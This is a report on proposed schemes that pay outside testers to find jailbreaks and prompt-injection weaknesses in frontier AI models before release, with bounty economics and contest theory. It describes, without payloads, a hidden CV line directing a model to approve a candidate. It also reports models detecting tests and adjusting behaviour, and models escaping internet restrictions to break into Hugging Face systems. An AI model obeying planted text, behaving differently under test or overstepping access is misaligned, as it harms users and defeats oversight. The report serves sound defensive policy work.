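# Paying outsiders to find weaknesses in AI models before release, as a tool of regulation

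## What it means to pay outsiders to find weaknesses before release

A company that has trained a new AI model can invite outsiders to attack it before release and pay those who succeed. Software firms have long made offers of this kind, which they call bug bounties. Under the regulatory version, a government would require the developer to open the model to outside testers, and anyone from a lone researcher to a competing AI company could win a prize for showing a weakness. The findings would then influence when the model is released and with what protections. No country appears to run such a scheme in full. Companies, public institutes and contest organisers have each tried parts of it, and most of the evidence on how the whole might work comes from those trials or from other fields.

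The schemes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best available performance. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to learn where it is weak. Security professionals took the term from military exercises.

### Weaknesses in models and bugs in software

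Developers put safeguards around a model: training that makes it refuse certain requests, filters on what goes in and comes out, and monitoring of how people use it. An input that gets past them is a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks open up a single topic, while a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research that one of them carried out on four frontier models. By combining simple techniques that were already public, the researchers got universal jailbreaks to work on two of the four, and the number they found ran from the tens into the hundreds. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has both direct experience and a stake in outside testing.)

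A model can have a dangerous capability without malfunctioning. For example, it may be able to give real help with a biological weapon. Testers can look for such capabilities in a version without safeguards, but searching for jailbreaks makes sense only when the safeguards are on.

AI agents act on a user's behalf by reading email, browsing websites or running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, which the agent then follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The candidate does not need access to the recruiter's system to do this.

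David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares attacks on language models with SQL injection to show where the analogy with software breaks down. In SQL injection, a decades-old software flaw, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never mistakes one for the other. But a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully cure the equivalent flaw in models and can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes these models, so their weaknesses are often hard to pin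 down and can still be easy to exploit.

Models also give different outputs on different runs of the same input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, describes hijacking attacks on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% with a single attempt and 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times. An attack that works one time in twenty will work at least once in 25 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A useful report therefore has to state how often the bad output appears, as Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), and whoever checks the report has to run the input many times.

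Fixing a model's known weaknesses is little evidence that it will resist new attacks. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model and reached an 81% success rate. The model is now two years old and the percentages would differ today, but frontier models are still vulnerable. In the contest behind CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026), participants hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once.

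People disagree about how much a developer can fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They report that Google says such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, reports are quite useful to the developer, though a company that has blocked one class still has no list of the others.

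No one can prove that an AI model has no weaknesses left. Testing cannot prove that for ordinary software either, but engineers have formally proved that a few complex programs work as intended. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a compiler and the core of an operating system, and report substantial scepticism among the experts they convened about doing the same for modern AI. Any string of letters, numbers and symbols is a possible input to a language model, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), conclude that red teaming should measure how likely unwanted behaviour is for a given amount of money, skill or time. On that view, finding no weaknesses means very little unless one knows how hard the testers looked. It means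 even less if the model behaves differently under test. Some models can now tell a test from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an expert assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

### Who tests now, and who pays

The developer knows more than anyone about how it built the model and what its own tests showed, but it also has commercial reasons to release early. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company pursuing speed and market position also judges whether its own product is too risky to release, and its safety staff can be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early.

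Outside testers help less if the developer chooses them and decides what they may examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of the companies' policies. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate". Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the tests. Rehse and his co-authors add that a developer who sets the testers' rewards and writes up the results can cherry-pick both.

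Testing arrangements differ most usefully in who pays and what triggers the payment.

| Way of testing | Who searches | Who pays | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer's employees | The developer | Employment, whatever they find |
| Contracted experts | Specialists or firms that the developer picks | The developer | Time worked or a finished assignment |
| Government institute | Public employees, as at CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Employment, whatever they find |
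| Payment by result | Anyone whom the rules admit | The developer, a government or another sponsor | A valid finding |

In-house teams get the earliest and fullest access. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend them for the first stages of testing and for cases where trade secrets or legal concerns keep outsiders away. Contracted experts bring knowledge the company lacks, such as in medicine or law, but a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with its client. Government institutes have no product to sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, but doubt that governments alone can supply all the expertise and capacity needed.

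Payment by result shifts the cost of fruitless searching from the payer to the searchers, and it can attract people no developer would have thought to hire. But because a careful search that finds nothing earns nothing, the searcher has little reason to write it up, and the payer may never learn which parts of the model anyone examined.

Payment by result also leaves the developer's conflict of interest in place if the developer runs the programme. The developer still defines which weaknesses count, grades the reports and can bind everyone to secrecy, which is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint about existing company bounties. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that definitions of what counts vary widely. Google's programme, for example, recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it sends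 complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A regulator that wants prizes to discipline developers would have to take at least some of these decisions away from them.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Alder plans to release a model in six weeks. An organiser, the body that runs the scheme, gives access to finders, the outside people or firms that look for weaknesses in the hope of a reward. It also announces a bounty, a payment for each valid weakness under rules fixed beforehand. The bounty is $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and $2,000 for one that works on a single topic.

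On Monday a finder named Ines submits an input that draws forbidden answers on eight of ten test topics. Her report goes to the validator, who decides whether a weakness is real, new and serious. The validator runs the input fifty times on each topic, asks a chemist whether the answers would actually help anyone do harm, and approves the $20,000. On Wednesday a team from Birch also reports a universal jailbreak. Birch is a rival finder, because it sells a model that competes with Alder's. It has expert knowledge of such models and an interest in delaying Alder's launch. Its input is worded differently, but the validator thinks it exploits the same gap and marks it as a duplicate, a report of something another finder has already reported. Duplicates usually earn nothing. Birch protests that Alder's fix for Ines's input does not stop its own. With ordinary software, the two sides could look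 for the faulty code and check whether both reports trace back to it. Here the validator has to judge whether the two inputs exploit the same gap, and Birch's payment depends on that judgement.

A third finder, Omar, reports two single-topic jailbreaks and collects $4,000, bringing the total payout to $24,000. If the organiser had run a contest instead, it would have set a deadline and a fixed prize pool, say $60,000, to be split in proportion to points, with ten points for a universal jailbreak and one for a single-topic one. Ines would have ten of the twelve points and receive $50,000, and Omar would receive $10,000. The organiser knows the cost of a contest in advance, but each finder's reward depends on how well the others do.

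Ines may also have run a legal risk, since probing for harmful outputs can break a developer's terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a promise in a contract or in law not to punish good-faith testing, removes that risk. Longpre and Appel want developers to give one to any researcher who follows the published rules.

### From company practice towards regulation

Bounties for AI weaknesses entered the policy literature as a set of open questions. Brundage and colleagues listed them in an appendix of research topics to their 2018 report, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford. They asked whether software bounties would extend to AI, whether to encourage AI vendors to offer them, and whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where a vendor was unwilling or unable. They also asked what the equivalent of a patch would be for an AI system.

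In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged developers to pilot "bias and safety bounties", because people outside a company had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems and report them. They recognised that the analogy with software bug bounties was imperfect, and suggested that a bounty might sometimes be worth paying even when no fix was in sight, since telling users about a limitation has value in itself. They also warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance, and that a poorly specified bounty could draw talent to the wrong work. Under this voluntary proposal, developers would choose whether to run a programme and set its terms.

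The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but does not say how to do it. In April 2024, soon after the European Parliament approved the Act, Rehse and colleagues, economists linked to the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, proposed that independent organisers pay people who find weaknesses, at the developer's expense, according to how harmful and novel each finding is. By September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had launched bounties for getting past their safeguards, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* (2025). The two agencies cautioned that sorting reports could cost a great deal and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Lawmakers have so far chosen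 other measures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluators, and an Illinois law calls for annual outside audits.

### Why "before release" matters

A weakness found before launch gives the finder or a regulator bargaining power, because the developer still wants to release the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe outside testers who got around the safeguards against sexual images in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which the company then strengthened before deployment. A discovery after launch can be much more disruptive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount how a narrow alleged jailbreak concerning cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. If a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, later fixes cannot reach the copies already made, so the weeks before release may be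 the only chance to act.

An unreleased model faces fewer attackers than a released one because the developer or organiser must let each of them in, and each extra person could leak trade secrets or the jailbreaks themselves. How useful the findings are also depends on which version is tested. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing a version without safeguards can reveal the model's basic level of risk, but that the findings may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model. A version close to launch may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that the released product will have. Only the released system matches what users get, but testing it comes too late to influence the launch.

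Some of the danger also arises before launch. Charnock and colleagues report that models OpenAI was testing internally got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A scheme that lets outsiders in only when the developer is ready to launch would come too late for an incident like that.

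## Proposed schemes and how they would work

No one appears to have published a complete plan for a scheme in which outsiders compete for prizes by finding weaknesses in AI models before release. Economists, a think tank and a few independent writers have designed parts of one, and they disagree most about who should pay.

### A reward that rises with harm and novelty

Rehse and colleagues come closest to proposing something a regulator could adopt. They work in market design, the branch of economics that writes rules under which people pursuing their own gain produce a useful result. They see red teaming as a way to learn how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave. They want the organiser to first specify which use of the model is being tested, because making up facts is acceptable in a tool for novelists but not in a political news service.

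The organiser specifies a use for the model, and outside testers look for weaknesses in that use. In a hypothetical case, they might find that someone with a nurse's training and $5,000 to spend has a one-in-three chance of getting dangerous dosage advice out of a medical chatbot. A regulator can then decide whether to accept that risk, as regulators do for other products.

The scheme separates the roles of developer, organiser, finder and validator. The developer commissions the organiser, which recruits finders and validators and runs the platform through which they access the model. Validators check that each input falls within the agreed use before they judge the output. ZEW, the authors' institute, adds in its press release that independent parties should fill all four roles. In many developers' in-house exercises, testers graded their own success, which Rehse and his co-authors think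 makes it hard to pay by results.

Paying more for more harmful findings steers finders towards the worst behaviour, and paying more for novel ones keeps a large crowd from piling onto one known trick, without anyone having to assign territories. Rehse and his co-authors give no formula or sums, but the choice of formula greatly affects what finders earn. Suppose the reward were $1,000 multiplied by a harm score from 1 to 10 and a novelty score from 0 to 1. A finder who reuses a known trick to get a very harmful answer (9 for harm, 0.1 for novelty) would earn $900, and one who finds a new route to a moderately harmful answer (5 and 0.8) would earn $4,000. If the organiser instead scored novelty out of 10 and added the two scores, the old trick would earn $10,000 and the new one $13,000, so copying would pay over three-quarters as much as discovery. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red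 Teaming*, by Rehse, Valet and Walter, later tested the novelty reward in an experiment.

Developers would pay for all this, as companies pay for their own financial audits. One reason is that a firm whose product puts others at risk should bear the cost of checking it. The other is that paying for each finding gives developers an incentive to look for weaknesses themselves. If each valid finding costs Alder, the invented developer, $20,000, and its own staff can find and fix a weakness for $12,000, Alder saves money by looking first. For start-ups that cannot afford the bill, one proposal is cheap loans or earmarked funding.

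The brief does not address a flaw in this incentive. Alder's bill also falls if the finders are weak, and because Alder commissions the organiser, the organiser has the same reason to be lenient as any contracted tester. A regulator could fix this by assigning organisers itself, or by drawing them at random from an approved list, without changing the rest of the design.

### Levermore's three models

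Patrick Levermore wrote *AI Safety Bounties* for the think tank Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023 to identify ways of adapting software bug bounties to AI that could be tried immediately. He interviewed people at AI developers, testing groups and a bounty platform, and recommended three types of bounty, ranked by how much he thought each would reduce catastrophic risk.

In his favourite scheme, an independent body publishes a list of dangerous capabilities and pays anyone who gets a publicly available model to show one that professional testers have missed. He suggested ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, for this role. Finders use the same interface as any customer, and the body publishes every submission it judges safe to publish. Prizes run from $1,000 to $1 million, though he expected nobody to win the largest. He estimated that a trial would take $500,000 and four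 months of staff time. The body could run the scheme without the developer's consent, but he advised getting it, partly because a developer can ban finders from its service.

In the next scheme, the developer runs the contest and a panel judges entries against broad criteria. Prizes are small, between $100 and $10,000, and the whole contest costs about $50,000. OpenAI ran a similar contest in 2022, the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher said that no entry had taught OpenAI's researchers much, and mostly blamed how the company had set up the contest.

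Only the remaining scheme might run before an AI model is released. A third party would pick about 20 people through skills tests and background checks. They would sign secrecy agreements, and their findings might never become public. They would then spend a week attacking a developer's internal system at secure terminals. The developer might also give them tools that the public lacks, such as the ability to retrain the model slightly or look at its internal activity. Each participant would get a few thousand dollars for expenses and could win up to $100,000. Levermore estimated a total cost of $260,000, including $200,000 in prize money. He borrowed the format from Hack the Pentagon, in which the US Department of Defense invited vetted hackers to attack its internal servers.

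Levermore thought that most other choices follow from the criteria for winning. If the criteria are precise and hard to meet, the organiser can offer a very large prize with little risk of paying it many times. Vague criteria force prizes down, and people who had run research prizes told him that they also put off established researchers. To get round this, Adam Gleave suggested that a finder could propose a type of problem, the organiser could name a price for proof of it, and the finder could then decide whether the work was worth doing. That would suit a regulator that cannot list every weakness in advance, though the regulator would have to negotiate each prize in the few weeks before launch.

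Levermore also considered bounties during training, which he thought would be much more likely to catch serious problems in time but costly for the developer. He doubted that bounties would stay worthwhile as models became more dangerous. A professional team tests inside a sealed environment, whereas a bounty hunter trying to show that a model can run a phishing scam might run a real one. He therefore wanted organisers to review every year how much access outsiders could safely have. He also worried that governments would know less about AI safety than developers or independent researchers, but this concern is dated because the British and American testing institutes did not exist when he wrote.

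### Fines that pay for the search

Both of these designs need a sponsor or a levy. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a "fine-insured bounty" system for ordinary crime, in which offenders' fines support the rewards. Everyone would have to carry insurance against at least a few million dollars of legal liability. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, which the insurer would pay. Private bounty hunters would gather the evidence, and whoever convinced a court of someone's guilt would collect a reward.

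The fine and the bounty are separate amounts. The fine gives insurers a reason to prevent offences, for instance by monitoring their clients, and the bounty determines how hard hunters look. Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, on Overcoming Bias, sets the fine at the social harm of one more offence, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. If an offence does $10 million of harm and hunters catch half of all cases, the fine is $20 million plus enforcement costs, so offenders pay for the harm on average. Hanson warns against a large gap between the two amounts, because hunters profit from bringing crimes about if bounties far exceed fines, and governments do if fines far exceed bounties.

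The website Extinction Bounties applies the idea to AI. Its page *The Goal*, still under construction, proposes fining anyone who develops prohibited AI an amount that matches the harm it could do to society. The first person to expose a violation would receive the whole bounty. Insurers would audit AI companies closely and raise premiums for risky ones. *The Gist*, also from the site, argues that secrets would not last because the more people share one, the more likely it is that somebody sells it. If each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

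The scheme's definition of prohibited AI is deliberately vague, suggesting that today's models are fine and that training a more powerful one probably is not. It is hard to see how an insurer could price that risk. The scheme also punishes development itself, while a prize scheme pays people to find weaknesses in a model that the developer is allowed to build. To use the scheme for finding weaknesses, a legislature would need a narrower rule, such as a ban on releasing a model that has a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. Finders would then look for violations after release, and the insurer, which would have to pay the fine, would have a strong reason to fund a search beforehand.

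Self-reporting is a bigger difficulty. The website lists as an advantage that offenders can turn themselves in and recover their own fine as the bounty. That may help a drug dealer who wants to leave the trade. But a developer could have a friendly finder report each weakness first and recover the fine, which would then have no deterrent effect. Setting the bounty well below the fine would limit the refund, but it would create the gap between the two that Hanson warns about.

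### Letting competitors search

None of these designs has rival developers do the searching. In a page of rough notes, Breslav (2023) imagined an open competition among evaluation businesses before deployment, with a bounty proportional to the model's training cost. The pool would shrink over time, and the developer would cover the costs. Adding rivals to this competition and filling its gaps from the other proposals gives a sequence that Alder can illustrate.

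Alder first gives the organiser a fixed copy of its model, including the filters and monitoring, and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. If the copy runs on Alder's machines, Alder could watch its rival Birch's attempts and block a promising one before the validator saw it, but a leak from the organiser's machines could expose Alder's most valuable asset. Levermore's secure terminals may be the best compromise, provided that the organiser controls the logs.

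The organiser then admits the rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so Alder would face at most four of them, and the same few companies would keep examining one another. The organiser also has to decide how much they may see, because Birch's people will learn what Alder's model can do weeks before customers do. The organiser could require Birch to use a team that has no part in building its own models and forbid that team to pass anything on, as companies do when they exchange secrets during merger talks. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided most of this problem when they tested each other's models in 2025 because the models were already public, though each relaxed some safety filters for the other.

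Alder then pays a share of the model's training cost into a prize pool before testing starts. If the model cost $300 million to train and the rule is 1%, Alder pays $3 million. Training cost is a fair guide to what a developer can afford, but the pool has to be divided according to the harm score because a model that was cheap to train can still have a severe weakness. The pool could instead come from public money or a common industry fund. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money for a new standards body, which would write the tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run them, but would not offer prizes.

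A prize that shrinks each day, as in Breslav's notes, encourages finders to report early and gives Alder time to fix the weaknesses. Hanson's bounty grows with the time since the crime, so that hard cases eventually attract someone. The shrinking prize seems better for a six-week window, because a growing one would tempt finders to delay reporting. Economic models of contests could be used to estimate how large the prize pool must be to attract serious effort.

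Validators then decide which reports count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing about jailbreaks in released models, want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. Where a developer grades the reports itself, they want an independent expert to hear appeals, and any decision to overrule that expert to need senior approval and appear in published statistics. The same rules would help a pre-release scheme, but validators would be hard to find because many of the people who know frontier models well enough work for Alder or one of the four rivals.

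After validation, Alder gets time to repair its model, and the organiser must decide what to make public and when. A jailbreak that works on Alder's model may also work on others that millions of people already use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a third party notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time and allow a limited period for fixes. The third party would then help finders publish under their own names, and would also publish how often jailbreaks are found, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Finders should also attack the repaired model, and the organiser could raise the prize with each new version to keep them interested.

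Some of the pool may be left at the end. If it goes back to Alder, Alder keeps the incentive to test early that Rehse and his co-authors wanted, but also profits from obstructing the finders. If the organiser always pays out everything, as in a pure contest, a trivial flaw could win a very large sum in a year when finders report little. The remaining money could instead pay finders who document a careful search that found nothing, which would also produce the record of effort that payment by result normally lacks. A regulator might prefer this, although it would have to judge whether a search was careful.

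The last step is the release decision. If any confirmed weakness stopped a launch, no model would launch, because finders so reliably break frontier models, and any rival could block a competitor's release. At the other extreme, the findings could be only advisory. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysts point out that OpenAI's 2026 policy plan comes close to this. Under that plan, CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline, so the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's staffing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the start. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling the model.

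The goal that Rehse and his co-authors set for red teaming suggests a workable middle course. The regulator would delay a release only if finders could still produce a severe failure after repairs with less than a stated amount of effort. To judge this, it would need to know how many hours and how much money all the finders spent, including those who failed, so the organiser would have to require finders to record both as a condition of entry.

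| Scheme | Who funds the rewards | What earns one | Does a finding delay release? | What becomes public | Unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehse and colleagues | The developer | Unwanted behaviour in an agreed use, by harm and novelty | The regulator learns the risk; no rule for delay | A standardised report, readership not settled | No pool; fewer findings mean a smaller bill |
| Rethink Priorities, independent body | Charitable or public money | A dangerous capability that professionals missed | No, the model is already out | Every submission judged safe | No rule |
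| Rethink Priorities, developer's contest | The developer | Whatever a panel values | No, the model is already out | Examples without the dangerous details | No rule |
| Rethink Priorities, vetted finders | Not settled | Broad criteria, judged by a panel | Possible, but no rule | Perhaps nothing | No rule |
| Extinction Bounties | The offender's insurer | First proof of prohibited development | The ban applies before release | Not settled | None; the first reporter takes the whole bounty |
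| Competitor scheme | The developer, by training cost | A weakness that independent validators confirm | Only if severe, cheap to find and unrepaired | Statistics, then methods after repair | Could pay for documented searches that found nothing |

### Paying the developer for safety

Rehse, Valet and Walter have also proposed a scheme that would pay developers instead of outside testers. ZEW's *Safe Generative AI*, from November 2024, describes a voluntary, EU-financed competition for developers. The organisers would set milestones for safety and other kinds of performance, and each developer whose model reached one would receive a sum fixed in advance. The EU would largely leave developers to choose their own methods. The economists cite vaccines, where similar programmes have already worked.

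Both proposals start from the same market failure. Developers earn money from more capable models but do not bear the risks these models impose on everyone else. The red-teaming brief would charge developers for the search for weaknesses. The competition would use taxpayers' money to buy safety innovation, which the market undersupplies. A government could do both, though it might then pay Alder for safety work that the threat of bounties would have produced anyway.

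The organisers would set the rewards by asking developers the smallest sum they would accept to pursue a milestone, using methods from economics that make it in a developer's interest to answer honestly. Defining the milestones is harder, because a developer will aim at whatever the test measures. The economists expect the most reliable tests to be open ones, in which members of the public submit tasks that make models misbehave or do especially well, and models are ranked on the results. The organisers would therefore need finders too, and would have to give good ones a reason to take part.

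## Theory of how prizes attract search

A finder has reason to search when the prize, multiplied by the chance of winning it, exceeds the cost of searching. Suppose that Ines, from the invented Alder case, would give up $4,000 in income and computing fees to spend a week looking for a universal jailbreak, and that the bounty is $20,000. She breaks even if her chance of winning is 20%. If she puts it at 30%, a week's search earns her $6,000 on average, and she should go ahead. (This assumes that she doesn't mind the risk. Someone with rent to pay may want better odds.)

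A finder's chance of winning the prize falls as more people search. Suppose each finder independently has a 30% chance of success, and luck decides who reports first and wins when several succeed. With n finders, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so each finder's chance of winning is (1 − 0.7ⁿ)/n.

| Finders searching | Chance that someone succeeds | Each finder's chance of the prize | Each finder's average winnings |
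|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.0% | $6,000 |
| 2 | 51% | 25.5% | $5,100 |
| 3 | 66% | 21.9% | $4,380 |
| 4 | 76% | 19.0% | $3,800 |
| 10 | 97% | 9.7% | $1,940 |

If searching costs each person $4,000, only three people search, and the chance of a discovery is 66%. Attracting ten searchers takes a prize of about $41,200. Even then, ten searchers may be no more likely to make a discovery than four or five independent ones, because people who have read the same public posts will try the same tricks.

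### How many people to invite

In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) study this decision when search costs differ from person to person and each person knows only their own. An organiser invites n people to look for one object and announces a prize, V. Each person decides whether to search. Anyone who searches finds the object with probability q, and if several people find it, a random draw picks the winner.

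In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, there is a cut-off, and people search if their cost is below it. Under fairly mild conditions only one such cut-off exists:

cut-off cost = V × (chance that someone finds the object) ÷ (expected number of searchers)

Suppose the prize is $20,000, each searcher has a 50% chance of success, and ten people are invited, with search costs spread evenly between zero and $20,000. Only those whose costs are below about $5,600 will search. On average, 2.8 of the ten search, and there is a 78% chance that at least one of them finds the weakness.

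A bigger prize always raises the chance of discovery, but inviting more people to search can lower it. More people could search, but each is less willing to because the prize is harder to win. In one of the economists' examples, most people's search costs are close to the value of the prize, and inviting three people instead of two lowers the chance of discovery from 31.1% to 29.2%. The drop is small, and it cannot happen if the object is hard enough to find. Regulators care most about weaknesses that are hard to find, so they can probably ignore this effect.

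More importantly, there is a limit to what even a huge crowd can do. Suppose searching costs the ablest finder $5,000 and others up to $25,000. With the same $20,000 prize, ten invited people find the object 48% of the time and a thousand find it 79% of the time, but no crowd exceeds 80%. The expected number of searchers levels off at 3.2, because with more searchers the average winnings would fall below $5,000. An unlimited crowd is certain to succeed only if some people can search at no net cost, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the reputation.

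Otherwise the organiser has to pay more. With the same costs and a very large crowd, the economists' formula implies a prize of about $31,500 for a 95% chance of discovery and $46,500 for 99%. If each searcher's chance of success were halved, both prizes would have to double.

Hiring an expert to search alongside the crowd also leads fewer others to take part, because the expert competes for the prize. Gersbach and colleagues show that a weak expert can therefore lower the overall chance of discovery.

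### One prize or several

An organiser with a fixed sum could also reward the second and third people to find the same weakness. Gersbach and colleagues show that giving everything to one winner attracts the most searchers, and that splitting it equally among all possible places attracts the fewest. Anyone who succeeds could win the first prize, but a second prize is paid only if somebody else succeeds too, so moving money from first to second prize gives people less reason to start searching. By this logic the validator in the Alder case was right to pay nothing for Birch's duplicate, though the model leaves out the disputes such decisions cause.

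A payer who counts the cost of the prize may want less search than a winner-takes-all prize produces. In an example with two finders, converted to dollars, the payer values the object at $40,000 and has $20,000 to give away. A single $20,000 prize leaves the payer $17,800 better off on average, and a 75:25 split leaves it $19,200 better off. But a single prize of about $17,100 does exactly as well as the split, because the payer gains from the smaller incentive, which doesn't require a second prize.

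### Planting a known flaw

Finders are less willing to start searching if they suspect there is nothing to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest that the organiser hide a flaw of its own and offer a prize for that as well. Most of a finder's work is learning the system and setting up tools, which is done once and can lead to either kind of flaw. The planted flaw therefore makes the finder more likely to win a prize for that work.

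Their worked example, again put into dollars, has two searchers, each with a search cost spread evenly between nothing and $20,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The organiser would gain $40,000 from the discovery and has a prize budget of $10,000. If it puts the whole budget on the real flaw, searchers take part only if their cost is below about $2,400, and the chance of finding a real flaw, if one exists, is 12%. If it moves about $3,200 to a planted flaw that every searcher will find, the cut-off rises to $4,400 and that chance rises to 21%. The organiser's average gain after paying prizes rises from about $1,760 to $2,220.

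One planted flaw is enough, because the flaw that is easiest to find attracts the most people per dollar. Planting one helps most when the organiser values real discoveries highly, real flaws are likely to exist and the budget is small. In this example, planting one would be pointless with a budget of about $18,800 or more.

Planting a flaw helps only if the search for it is also a search for real ones. If finders can recognise the planted flaw, collect the money and leave, the organiser has paid them without getting a search for real flaws. Finders also need to know that the planted flaw was really there. The organiser could publish a digital fingerprint of its description of the flaw beforehand and the description itself afterwards, or use a notary.

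In an AI model, the organiser might loosen one filter on a harmless topic, or train the model to drop a particular refusal under certain conditions. The organiser would then have to undo the change and check the repaired model, which would take some of the time before launch.

Planted flaws can also measure how thorough a search was. Software engineers tried this in the 1970s, seeding programs with known faults and counting how many the testers caught. If testers find eight of ten planted faults and twelve real ones, the estimate is fifteen real faults in total, with three still unfound. This estimate is too low if the planted faults were easier to find than the real ones, which seems likely because people can plant only faults they have thought of.

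Planted flaws can show how deeply people searched an AI model, even though the model has no meaningful total number of flaws from which to subtract those found. Suppose the organiser plants some flaws that took its own staff a day to find and others that took a week. If finders report all of the first kind and none of the second, their search probably reached only flaws that take about a day to find. Measuring depth this way requires several flaws of graded difficulty, whereas attracting people requires one very easy flaw, so an organiser that wants to do both has to budget for both kinds.

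Gersbach and colleagues add that the organiser could first read the reports from people who found a planted flaw. They cite evidence that fewer than a quarter of submissions to the major software bounty platforms are valid.

### What a company would choose to pay

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, work out the bounty that a profit-seeking software company would set. The company chooses a release date and a bounty. After release, outside experts and criminals race to find any severe flaw that remains. If an expert gets there first, the company pays the bounty, and if a criminal does, the company suffers the damage. Searching harder becomes more and more expensive for both. The most profitable bounty is

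p = ½ [L + (a/b)G − r] − ½ × [(m + n)(m + n − 1)/m] × (a/K)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Bounty for a severe flaw | To be calculated |
| L | Company's total loss if a criminal finds the flaw first | $400,000 |
| G | What a criminal expects to make from the flaw | $120,000 |
| r | Value to an expert of the reputation gained | $60,000 |
| a, b | How costly effort is for an expert and for a criminal | $20,000 each |
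| n, m | Number of experts and of criminals | 2 and 4 |
| K | Chance that a severe flaw remains at release | 0.5 |

Subtracting the second part, $150,000, from the first, $230,000, gives a bounty of $80,000. The bounty rises with the company's possible loss and with the criminals' gain, since criminals who stand to gain more search harder and the experts must then search harder too. It falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar's worth of reputation, because recognition partly replaces cash.

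More testing before release lowers K and with it the bounty. At K = 0.4 the bounty drops to $42,500, and below about 0.33 the company offers nothing. The company has to pay the bounty even in races that experts would have won without it, working for reputation. In return it gets extra effort from the experts, but less of it when they think there is probably nothing to find. As K falls, the benefit of the extra effort shrinks faster than the cost of the payouts.

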